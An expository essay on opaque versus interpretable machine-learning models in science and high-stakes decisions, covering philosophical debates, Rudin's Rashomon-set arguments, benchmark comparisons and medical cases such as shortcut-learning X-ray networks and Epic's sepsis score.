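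Sullivan's example of a weak link is a network that Wang and Kosinski built in 2018 to guess sexual orientation from photographs on American dating sites. With five photographs of each person, it had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, and prenatal hormones don't explain how people pose for those photographs. Sullivan concludes that the network, though accurate, offers no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from.

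A third network, Deep Patient, falls in between. It predicts 78 disorders from hospital records, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which ought to be easy. Its builders suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested does little to show whether they are ill. The network's predictions apparently reflected doctors' decisions as well as disease.

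All three networks are about equally opaque. Sullivan infers that opacity can't be the reason why people learn more from one than from another.

### Replies to Sullivan

This inference proves less than it seems to. If three plants in equally dark rooms grow at different rates because they get different amounts of water, that shows that water matters, but not that light is irrelevant. To test whether opacity matters, we would have to compare an opaque skin model with a readable one backed by equally good evidence. A dermatologist might learn a new warning sign from the readable model, while the opaque one could at most suggest that there was a sign to look for.

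The two problems are also hard to separate. Dermatologists know that certain features of a mole indicate cancer, but this knowledge supports the network only if the network responds to those features, and checking that requires some view of how it works. Researchers could tell that the face network's link to hormones was weak partly because they had found that it used grooming. Schelling did not have this difficulty because he chose the rule for moving the coins himself.

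Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan has misidentified the gap. A machine-learning model is built from data about its target, so it does have an empirical link to it. People lack knowledge of the causes behind the associations in the model, which Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty". On this view the models resemble what philosophers call phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without saying what produces it. An older example, though far shorter than a neural network, is Balmer's one-line formula of 1885, which gave the wavelengths of light from hydrogen almost thirty years before Bohr could explain them. The formula was very useful, and it helped Bohr, but having it was not the same as understanding hydrogen.

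A statistical argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose 30% of people with a certain blood marker develop a disease, compared with 10% of people without it. The marker might cause the disease, or a gene might cause both the marker and the disease. A network that predicts the disease from the marker will be equally accurate either way. But a drug that removes the marker would cut the risk from 30% to 10% in the first case and have no effect on it in the second. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this ambiguity is usual when a model has a great many inputs that are only proxies for causes. Many incompatible mechanisms then fit the same data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation shows that anyone has found the right one.

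McCormick's argument partly supports Sullivan, because it means the missing evidence has to come from outside the model. It also counts against expecting too much from readable models, since scientists couldn't use a short equation fitted to the same blood tests to tell the two mechanisms apart either.

Sullivan has since given transparency a larger role, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when a mistake would do more harm, a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency. That seems right, and it makes the original thesis much milder. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan still compares these models to deliberately unrealistic ones like Schelling's, which Jensen thinks exaggerates how much they explain.

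### Getting ideas from a network and proving them without it

Duede thinks philosophers have worried too much about what neural networks are like and paid too little attention to what scientists do with them. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, from the context of justification, where they show that those ideas are right. An idea can come from a dream as long as the evidence for it comes from elsewhere.

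Duede's main example is about knots. Mathematicians suspected that the geometric properties of knots were related to their algebraic properties, but did not know how. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so there probably was a connection. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each geometric property, and found that it was most sensitive to three. From these they defined a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it was related to the signature. Their first conjecture was false, so they corrected it and proved the new version.

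The network doesn't appear in the proof, so the theorem would be just as secure if the network's success had been a fluke. (Whether a proof can do this job if nobody can follow the proof itself is a separate question.)

Duede's contrast case is protein folding, where the network's output is itself the finding. Biologists can determine a protein's structure by experiment and compare it with the prediction, but the network is meant to spare them most of those experiments. Duede holds that a good record on past cases gives some support to a new prediction, but usually less than a discipline demands as justification. If so, the distinction can justify only some uses of opaque models, and arguably not the ones that save the most work.

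### Trusting a picture of a black hole

Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that a good enough set of outside checks can justify an output that nobody can trace. They chose a difficult case, the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio dishes around the world so that they act like one dish as wide as the Earth. The dishes are few and far apart, so the data have large gaps and are compatible with many pictures. Astronomers fill the gaps using several imaging methods and compare the results. They trust the bright ring in the image because their methods strongly favoured it, but they don't trust the bright spots along the ring, whose positions changed with the method.

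None of the official images relied on machine learning. But the astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse them (they took until 2025 to publish an image from 2021 data), and neural networks could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder set out conditions for using one safely. The network's training cases must cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers must keep track of any bias their choices introduce. They should also test it on problems that other methods have already solved. Before they trust it on something new, its results should agree with those of independent methods.

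An asteroid search shows how this can work. Volunteers marked asteroid trails in Hubble telescope images, and researchers used those marks to train a network, which then found 2,487 possible new trails in the archive. The scientists examined these themselves and confirmed 1,701, only about two-thirds, but they didn't have to look inside the network to decide which to keep.

In one cosmology project, a neural network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10% from just one galaxy. It failed when the researchers gave it galaxies from a different simulation program, and they couldn't easily tell what it had learned from the first program's galaxies.

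Doboszewski and Elder's conditions also rule out some attractive results. An algorithm called PRIMO, which is not currently a neural network, has produced a black-hole image twice as sharp as the original. It gets the extra detail from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, and no independent method can yet check detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, so Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on it. They are more worried about the simulations, because no single simulation of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy passes all eleven tests against observations. Astronomers can't tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is wrong.

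This is a convincing case that people can have good reason to trust a method without following it, but it depends on somebody maintaining the other methods. If astronomers stopped using the slower imaging methods because the network was always right, they would have nothing to compare its results with when they applied it to something new.

### Theories that nobody grasps

Even with a trustworthy picture of a black hole, people still have to explain black holes. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) asks what would happen if machines took over the explaining too, and produced theories that predicted experiments very accurately but that no human could understand. Similarly, chess players already accept an engine's move because the engine wins, though even grandmasters can't always say why the move is good.

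Jeannot thinks science would lose a lot if its theories were opaque, since scientists use theories for more than prediction. Understanding a theory helps them spot errors, form new hypotheses by analogy, and connect one field with another. Scientists who had only opaque theories might need AI to explain them as well as to produce them, and Jeannot sees no obvious way out of that dependence.

So far this is a warning about what might happen. Jeannot doesn't name a working scientific theory that nobody understands, and one of the successes he mentions counts against his warning. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, in a few hours, a problem he had been working on for weeks. Understanding the solution doesn't require knowing how Claude found it. The worry is stronger where the opaque model is itself the result, as with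 Deep Patient.

Opacity can also make it harder to learn from failure. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares language models with airliners. After a crash, investigators read the flight recorders, reassemble the wreckage and work backwards to the cause, which is how flying became safer. When a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to identify the bad output but not what inside the model produced it.

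In the comments, Kenny Easwaran pointed out that people who rely on human experts can't see all of the experts' reasoning either, and Schliesser agreed. Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, replied that an auditor can at least question officials afterwards about what they did. Officials may misremember or lie, but an investigator can compare their accounts with one another and with the files. No one can currently check the inside of a large language model in this way.

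### How tools can change what scientists try to do

Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic, because opacity hinders some scientific aims but not others. Biologists who want to explain a cancer try to describe its mechanism, meaning the parts involved and how they interact. The best-performing networks in cancer genomics have far too many parts to serve as such a description, and biologists can't match those parts to genes or processes in the cell. But biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types, and a network can be useful for this because they can check its types against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it sorted the tumours.

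Ratti adds that people still choose the data and the question, and decide which errors are worse. For instance, a team building a tumour detector has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a cancer.

But Ratti also argues that influence runs the other way. If the available tools are good at classifying and bad at explaining, biologists who adopt them will tend to do more classifying, even if they still regard explanation as the goal of their field. This danger seems more realistic than Jeannot's, because it doesn't require any theory to be beyond human understanding, only that fewer people look for one. Ratti's point also qualifies Duede's reassurance, since a network that only suggests ideas still influences which ideas people pursue.

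### Evidence from 4.9 million papers

Ratti offers no figures on how far this has gone, but a study by Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), *From inference to prediction*, is relevant. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for publications from 1990 to 2025 that named at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. They found 4,945,090, of which 28% were in computer science, 23% in engineering and 15% in medicine.

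They then labelled each technique by its goal. "Inference" techniques, mainly linear and logistic regression, show how particular variables are related. "Prediction" techniques are neural networks and other complex methods that reduce error but are not easy to interpret. They labelled the rest "other".

Logistic regression was the most common term over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the papers, compared with 7% for neural networks and 4% for deep learning (networks with many layers). But deep learning has grown very quickly since 2015, and the share of papers that mention regression has fallen, with a pronounced drop in the health and life sciences. The results for the social sciences are less clear. Regression declines markedly when the study groups those disciplines together, but it holds steady or gains slightly in the social sciences and economics when the study compares individual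 fields before and after 2015.

The study describes two waves. From 2015 to 2021, researchers mostly trained networks on their own data and could report how they had done it. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models, where the researcher controls only the prompt and a company usually controls everything else. Commercial secrecy therefore makes these models opaque, in addition to their size. Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction is replacing interpretable explanation as the standard of good work, even in fields that used to require explanation, a shift they connect with intellectual debt.

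Their data show that methods have changed but are weak evidence that understanding has been lost. The labels describe techniques, not what people used them for. A hospital that uses logistic regression only to forecast deaths is classed as inference. The asteroid hunters are classed as prediction, although finding asteroids is a step towards understanding them. Researchers may also be less likely to mention a routine regression in an abstract than a fashionable neural network.

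The study also argues that regression is losing ground to the rest of science, and not just to deep learning, but a further problem with its measure is that it can rate a technique as growing more slowly than its field when the technique is growing faster. As described, the measure divides the growth in a technique's share of machine-learning papers by the growth of the field's whole literature. Suppose a field publishes 5% more papers than last year, while its regression papers rise from 100 to 110 and its machine-learning papers of all kinds rise from 1,000 to 1,300. Regression is growing twice as fast as the field, but its share of the machine-learning papers has dropped from 10% to about 8.5%. The measure comes out at roughly 0.81, and the study treats anything below 1 as growing more slowly than the field.

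A better test of Ratti's worry would be to sample papers on the same diseases from before and after 2015 and have specialists record how many propose a mechanism and how many go on to test it.

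## Whether accuracy requires a model people cannot read

Leo Breiman thought people usually have to choose between a model they can read and one that predicts well. In his 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistics, he wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors" and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. He had tried many models on the same borrowers and found that all those using 27 to 36 facts about each person did equally well on new cases. A readable scorecard did slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that it was the norm.

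### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is probably the best-known critic of opaque models in courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of adding a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model. An explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so the explanation must sometimes disagree. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten.

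Even if an explanation closely matches a model's predictions, it may be wrong about how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, but not race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has worked with, so a second model based on race could match many of the predictions. A defendant given the second model as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the first one used race.

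Rudin thinks courts and hospitals rarely have to accept models people cannot read for the sake of accuracy, at least when the data are a table whose columns mean something, such as age or blood pressure. One widely known chart of the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility comes from DARPA, a research agency of the US military, and was drawn without any data.

Rudin came to this view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records that went back to the 1880s. Elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power company's engineers could read the regressions, and their comments helped Rudin's team find faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions. A benchmark that gives every method the same fixed dataset can't measure this benefit, so the benchmarks below may somewhat understate how accurate readable models can be in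 practice.

### Models that fit on an index card

For Rudin, a simple model is one that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Several kinds qualify.

A sparse decision tree reaches its answer after a few questions. CART, a program that Breiman and others published in 1984, builds a tree one question at a time, taking whichever question helps most at that moment. This can produce a long tree where a short one would have done. Newer programs look for the tree with the lowest value of

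share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

where a leaf is an end point of the tree and λ is the price of having one more. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. A tree with four leaves and a 30% error rate would score 0.34 and beat a tree with ten leaves and a 26% error rate, which would score 0.36. Testing every possible tree would take far too long, but mathematicians have proved theorems that let a computer discard most of them untested. A search can now finish in seconds or minutes.

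In a point score such as CURB65, people add up a few whole numbers. A computer can choose both the items and their points. Rudin's example is a five-item score that estimates the chance that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A total of 0 means a 26.9% chance, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. People aged 18 to 24 get a point for their age, and people of 40 or over lose one. If two prisoners each have one point for past arrests, the estimated risk is therefore 73.1% for a 24-year-old and 26.9% for a 40-year-old.

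A generalized additive model uses curves instead of points:

log-odds of the outcome = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance. Each x is a fact about the person, and each f is a curve fitted to the data by the computer. To read the curve for age, you find the person's age on the horizontal axis and check the curve's height there. A height above zero raises the estimated risk, and a height below zero lowers it.

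Suppose b is −0.4, the curve for past arrests is at 0.3 for two arrests, and the curve for age falls from 0.9 at age 20 to −0.8 at age 50 and then stays flat. With two past arrests, a 20-year-old has a total of 0.8, which is a 69% risk, while a 50-year-old and a 60-year-old both have a total of −0.9, which is a 29% risk. These numbers are invented, but Rudin says the risk of reoffending does fall with age and then level off. A linear model can't show this, because it must raise or lower the score by the same amount for every year of age. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because the simple models of the time were linear models and CART trees.

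In an additive model, each curve has the same shape for everyone, so the model can't represent an interaction, such as two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Researchers can add a term for a particular pair of inputs, but then people have to read a surface instead of a line, and a model with dozens of these terms would no longer fit on the card.

### Three rules against COMPAS

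COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It takes more than 130 factors. Researchers including Rudin used a program called CORELS to search for the best short list of rules for defendants in Broward County, Florida. In under a minute it produced this one:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
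3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the county's data, Rudin reports, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and of missed arrests.

A defence lawyer can see that the list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no criminal record, and argue that this is unjust. With COMPAS, a judge may not even know that the score ignores how serious the current charge is. A short list also leaves less room for clerical error. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

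But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for an opaque neural network. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could read it if the company published it. In Jenna Burrell's terms, it is opaque because of secrecy rather than scale. The comparison therefore shows that courts have little reason to buy a secret formula, but it doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine learning. On that point Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found readable methods about as accurate as standard machine-learning ones.

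Rudin argues that nobody has replaced COMPAS with a four-line rule because a company can't charge much for a rule that anyone can copy.

### Why noisy data may have a simple model

Rudin and several colleagues have also tried to explain why simple models so often keep up. Their explanation is about the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f in the family with error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

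Here θ is how much accuracy the researchers are willing to give up. If the best model is wrong in 28% of cases and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error rate of 29% or less belongs to the set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, begin with outcomes that the data can't settle. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again may depend on whether he finds a job next month, which nobody knows yet. A simple way to represent such noise is to suppose that chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes. A model that used to be wrong at a rate L is now wrong when it had the right answer and chance reversed the outcome, or when it had the wrong answer and chance left the outcome alone. Its new error rate is

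ρ(1 − L) + (1 − ρ)L = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

If two models have error rates of 5% and 10%, and chance reverses 30% of outcomes, their error rates become 32% and 34%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to two. With 500 test cases, the typical sampling error in each rate also rises from about one point to about two, so researchers who could easily tell the models apart before will now struggle to.

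A complex model can fit the noise in its training data and so predict less well on new cases than it did in training. Semenova and colleagues say that researchers who notice this switch to a simpler family of models. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real data sets, the decision trees that predicted best became shallower. They also found, on 19 data sets, that good models make up a larger share of a simple family than of a complex one, and they prove this for decision trees under certain conditions.

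*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last step, which is geometric, with a picture of balls inside a larger region. Two models are close if they make similar predictions. If every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ, then any ball of radius δ contains a simple model. Similarly, if nowhere in a country is more than 10 km from a post office, any district big enough to hold a circle of radius 10 km must contain one. If the Rashomon set has room for four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models, all nearly as accurate as the best complex model because they are in the set.

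Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, show how the size of the set of good models matters by imagining that the simple models are a random sample drawn from 100,000 complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that a simple, accurate model exists. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must be about ten times larger. They admit that the example is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

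### What the argument assumes

The geometric step assumes that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in measured error, and that every complex model has a simple model close to it. The second assumption is plausible if the simple models are additive models with a few pair terms or trees of moderate depth, but not if they are lists of three rules. So the proof can show that a simpler model exists without showing that it is very short.

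Nobody can check directly whether the Rashomon set is large enough, because that depends on errors in cases that haven't happened yet. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest trying several very different methods on the same data as an indirect test. If they all do about equally well, the set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worthwhile. The connection between noise and large Rashomon sets is less secure than the geometry, since Semenova and colleagues say it rests mostly on experiments.

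Another difficulty is that noise narrows the gap between two models but doesn't close it. In the example above, 50,000 test cases would reduce the sampling error to about 0.2 points, making the two-point gap obvious again. A lender with millions of customers may care a great deal about two points. The noise argument is therefore most convincing when data are scarce, as they often are in medicine.

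Rudin limits the argument to tables of noisy data. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the labels contain little noise, and Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate work on images and language. Rudin had argued earlier that even image models can be partly readable, for instance if they classify a picture by comparing it with known cases. Rudin and colleagues would also allow an opaque model that is always right, or one whose output needs no explanation, such as a program that traces the outline of an organ on a scan. But Rudin wrote in 2025 that huge networks had made no difference on noisy tables and could not make one.

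### The credit data that FICO released

In 2018 FICO, as Fair Isaac is now known, released data on borrowers for a competition to explain black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organizers thought that no readable model would be accurate enough. The data give 23 facts about each person's credit history, and the task is to predict who will fail to repay. These are some of the results on cases the models had not seen:

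| Model | Readable | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | no | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | no | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Neural network with eight layers | no | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | no | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | yes | 72.3% | 0.790 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Additive model in two layers | yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |

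Boosted trees are a long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The two-layer model combines the inputs into a few subscores, then combines the subscores. A single tree with seven leaves, which a computer found in about eight seconds, was also right about 72% of the time.

Most of these scores vary by 0.02 or more from one test sample to another, so their exact order means little. The readable models lost no accuracy here. But Rudin and colleagues note that this seems to be an unusually hard group of borrowers, all at high risk of default, which is where one would expect complex methods to help least.

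The models were similarly accurate but relied on different facts. When the researchers scrambled the data on how much of their available credit borrowers were using, logistic regression's loss rose by 23%, while the two-layer model's loss didn't change. Of the three facts compared, the two-layer model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries. So two banks could each adopt an accurate, readable model and teach their staff different reasons why people default.

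Reading one good model shows people what that model uses, but not what every good model has to use. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants readable models to add to what a profession knows. Rudin and colleagues propose looking at the whole Rashomon set instead. Programs can now list every good sparse tree for some data sets. For the COMPAS data, researchers have displayed the best 1,365 trees in an interactive chart so that specialists can choose one that fits what they already know. This helps to rule out silly models, but it may also let specialists keep whichever model agrees with their existing beliefs.

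### Comparisons across many data sets

One data set isn't enough to settle the matter, particularly since Hoadley's evidence also came from credit scoring. The largest recent comparison of readable models is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets. The task was to predict a quantity in 137 of them and to choose between two classes in the other 79.

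In predicting quantities, the methods ranked clearly. The explainable boosting machine, an additive model that builds its curves out of many small trees, did best. A group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation that fits the data, came second, and plain linear models were near the bottom. This supports Rudin's complaint that people underrate readable models by testing only linear ones. In predicting classes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, the simplest probability method, did badly, but the rest were hard to tell apart.

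One result is less favorable to Rudin's argument. Optimal sparse trees were smaller than ordinary ones, but they took roughly a hundred times longer to train and were slightly less accurate. Billa and colleagues had limited the ordinary trees to a depth of six, so these were fairly readable too. Searching harder for the best small tree seems to do more to reduce its size than to improve its accuracy.

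But Billa and colleagues compare readable models only with one another, so their rankings can't show how much accuracy people lose by refusing opaque ones. A September 2026 study by Selbæk and Hammer, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compares readable models with opaque ones, although its main subject is post-hoc explanation. They trained and tuned four kinds of opaque model and repeated the test on 20 random splits of each data set. On the eight data sets with two classes, the opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one.

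An additive model therefore ranks 17 fewer pairs correctly in every thousand than an opaque one. It makes 100 mistakes instead of 83, or about a fifth more. The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, so someone who chose the best kind for each data set would probably gain more accuracy over an additive model.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions, which an additive model leaves out. Their eight data sets range from diabetes to spam e-mail. People can usually tell whether an e-mail is spam by reading it, so the labels have less noise, and from Rudin's argument we would expect a gap there. The average across all eight data sets can't show whether there is also a gap for diabetes.

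They also tried to rebuild the opaque models from post-hoc explanations. For each input, they drew a curve of its average effect according to SHAP, then added up the curves. The result had an AUC of 0.895, about the same as the additive model fitted directly to the data. So a doctor who looks at only one curve per input learns no more by starting from an opaque model. The opaque models' extra accuracy comes from interactions that the curves leave out.

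### Networks trained on other tables

A newer kind of network poses a harder test for Rudin's claim about noisy tables. A tabular foundation model is a network that has already trained on a great many tables. Given a new table with known answers, it uses those rows as examples and predicts the answers for other rows, without adjusting its weights. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared such models with readable ones in 386 evaluations, drawn from four collections of data sets. These are the average accuracies of one foundation model, TabICLv2, and three other methods:

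| Collection | Data sets | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees (CatBoost) | Explainable boosting machine | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 83.3% |

The explainable boosting machine matches boosted trees, which are also opaque, in two collections and trails them by one or two points in the others. But it trails TabICLv2 in every collection, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of data sets, is about 3.5 points, or 35 extra mistakes in every 1,000 cases.

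This is the best evidence against Rudin's statement that huge networks can't improve on noisy tables, but it isn't conclusive, because the collections mix noisy tables with clean ones. Eisenberg and colleagues also limited each method to 1,600 training rows, which probably helps a network already trained on other tables. But many medical data sets are that small, so the advantage could be real there.

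It may also expose a gap in the noise argument. Semenova and colleagues assume that researchers fit a complex model to the noisy data, find that it does worse than expected on new cases, and switch to a simpler one. A foundation model doesn't fit its weights to the new table, so it may largely avoid this failure. A readable model of equal accuracy could still exist, but the methods in this comparison didn't find one.

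The hybrid in the last column, Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, recovers much of the lost accuracy. It first fits one linear equation to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table. Then, for each new person, it uses the network to select up to 400 similar people and fits a second linear equation that corrects the first. The sum of the two is an equation for that person that shows how much each input contributes. On average, the hybrid is 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2.

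A patient could check the arithmetic in that equation but could not find out why the network chose those 400 people. An input with a weight of zero may still have affected the choice. On ten of the data sets, the shared equation alone was right 76% of the time, and the personal corrections raised this to 90%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on a selection that nobody can follow. Each patient also gets a different equation, so medical students would have no single rule to learn.

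The accuracy lost by using a readable model seems to range from nothing, on the credit data, to several percentage points elsewhere, and no theory yet predicts the loss for a new problem. Rudin has proposed that any organization introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. This modest requirement would let a hospital compare the two before deciding whether the difference in accuracy justifies using a model its staff cannot read.

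## What opaque models were found to have learned

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Their most accurate model was a neural network, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. They still chose logistic regression for use on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

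### Asthma and pneumonia

The project had also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics that care.

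The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing asthma from its inputs, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also got extra care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers only had to change one weight to fix it.

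The researchers found the fault in two readable models and only inferred that the neural network shared it, although people often tell this story as one about a dangerous neural network. The inference is reasonable, since a flexible model trained on similar records would probably pick up the same pattern.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which records 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained several models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

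| Model | Readable | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pair terms | yes | 0.858 |

The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the best additive model, which adds up one curve per input, roughly matched the network.

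The additive model also gave asthmatics a lower risk of death, which was visible on its graph for asthma. Doctors can delete that graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing it takes medical judgement because the records contain little about asthmatics who stayed at home, so they can't show how many of those patients would have died.

Other graphs showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Apparently the people who compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero. A reader could notice this problem without looking for it, as with the errors that the power company's engineers found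 for Rudin's team.

### X-ray networks that recognised the source

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data for a reason unrelated to what the model is meant to learn. In medical images, a shortcut can come from the hospital or the imaging machine.

Suppose researchers pool 1,000 chest X-rays from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia with 1,000 from a hospital where 1% do. A network that recognises only which hospital took the picture, perhaps from a marker in the corner, gives every patient at the first hospital a high score and every patient at the second a low one. Its AUC on the pooled pictures is about 0.78, but within either hospital it is 0.5, no better than guessing. (These figures are invented.)

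In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. They trained networks on X-rays from some sites, tested them on X-rays from others, and found that performance varied.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a clearer case. Researchers trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The networks did very well on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The researchers expected a collection from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts, but networks trained on one did just as badly elsewhere.

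Carefully cleaning the data may not solve the problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* removed the obvious giveaways. It matched ages better, because some earlier studies had compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who had other kinds of pneumonia, and it cropped the pictures to the lungs. The networks still found something that identified each image's source. The paper offers only guesses about what it was. Sicker patients may have been lying down, or a hospital may have used one machine only on its COVID-19 ward.

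### The sepsis score

Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, which makes medical records software, built a score to warn of it. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the score before anyone independent had evaluated it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an outside test of the sepsis score over 38,455 hospital stays. The score had an AUC of 0.63 and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Those rates imply that in every 1,000 stays, about 66 patients had sepsis. The score flagged 22 of them and missed 44, while raising about 159 false alarms.

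Doctors and nurses had been using the score without realising how poor it was. Sánchez thinks this is because they see alerts one patient at a time. A nurse who gets a false alarm can't tell from that one case whether false alarms are rare or, as here, make up 88% of alerts.

Other outside tests of the same score gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so the 0.63 measured at one hospital network does not hold everywhere. The problem wasn't confined to sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools and found lower and more variable AUCs than the company had reported.

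Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a penalised regression, a weighted sum with the same weights at every hospital, and the second as a large set of boosted trees that each hospital trains on its own patients' data. The second version is therefore harder to understand.

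The second version of the sepsis model also seems to be much more accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where the model had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Its performance still varied a lot between institutions, and it still produced many alerts, most of them false. The researchers advise every hospital to test it locally.

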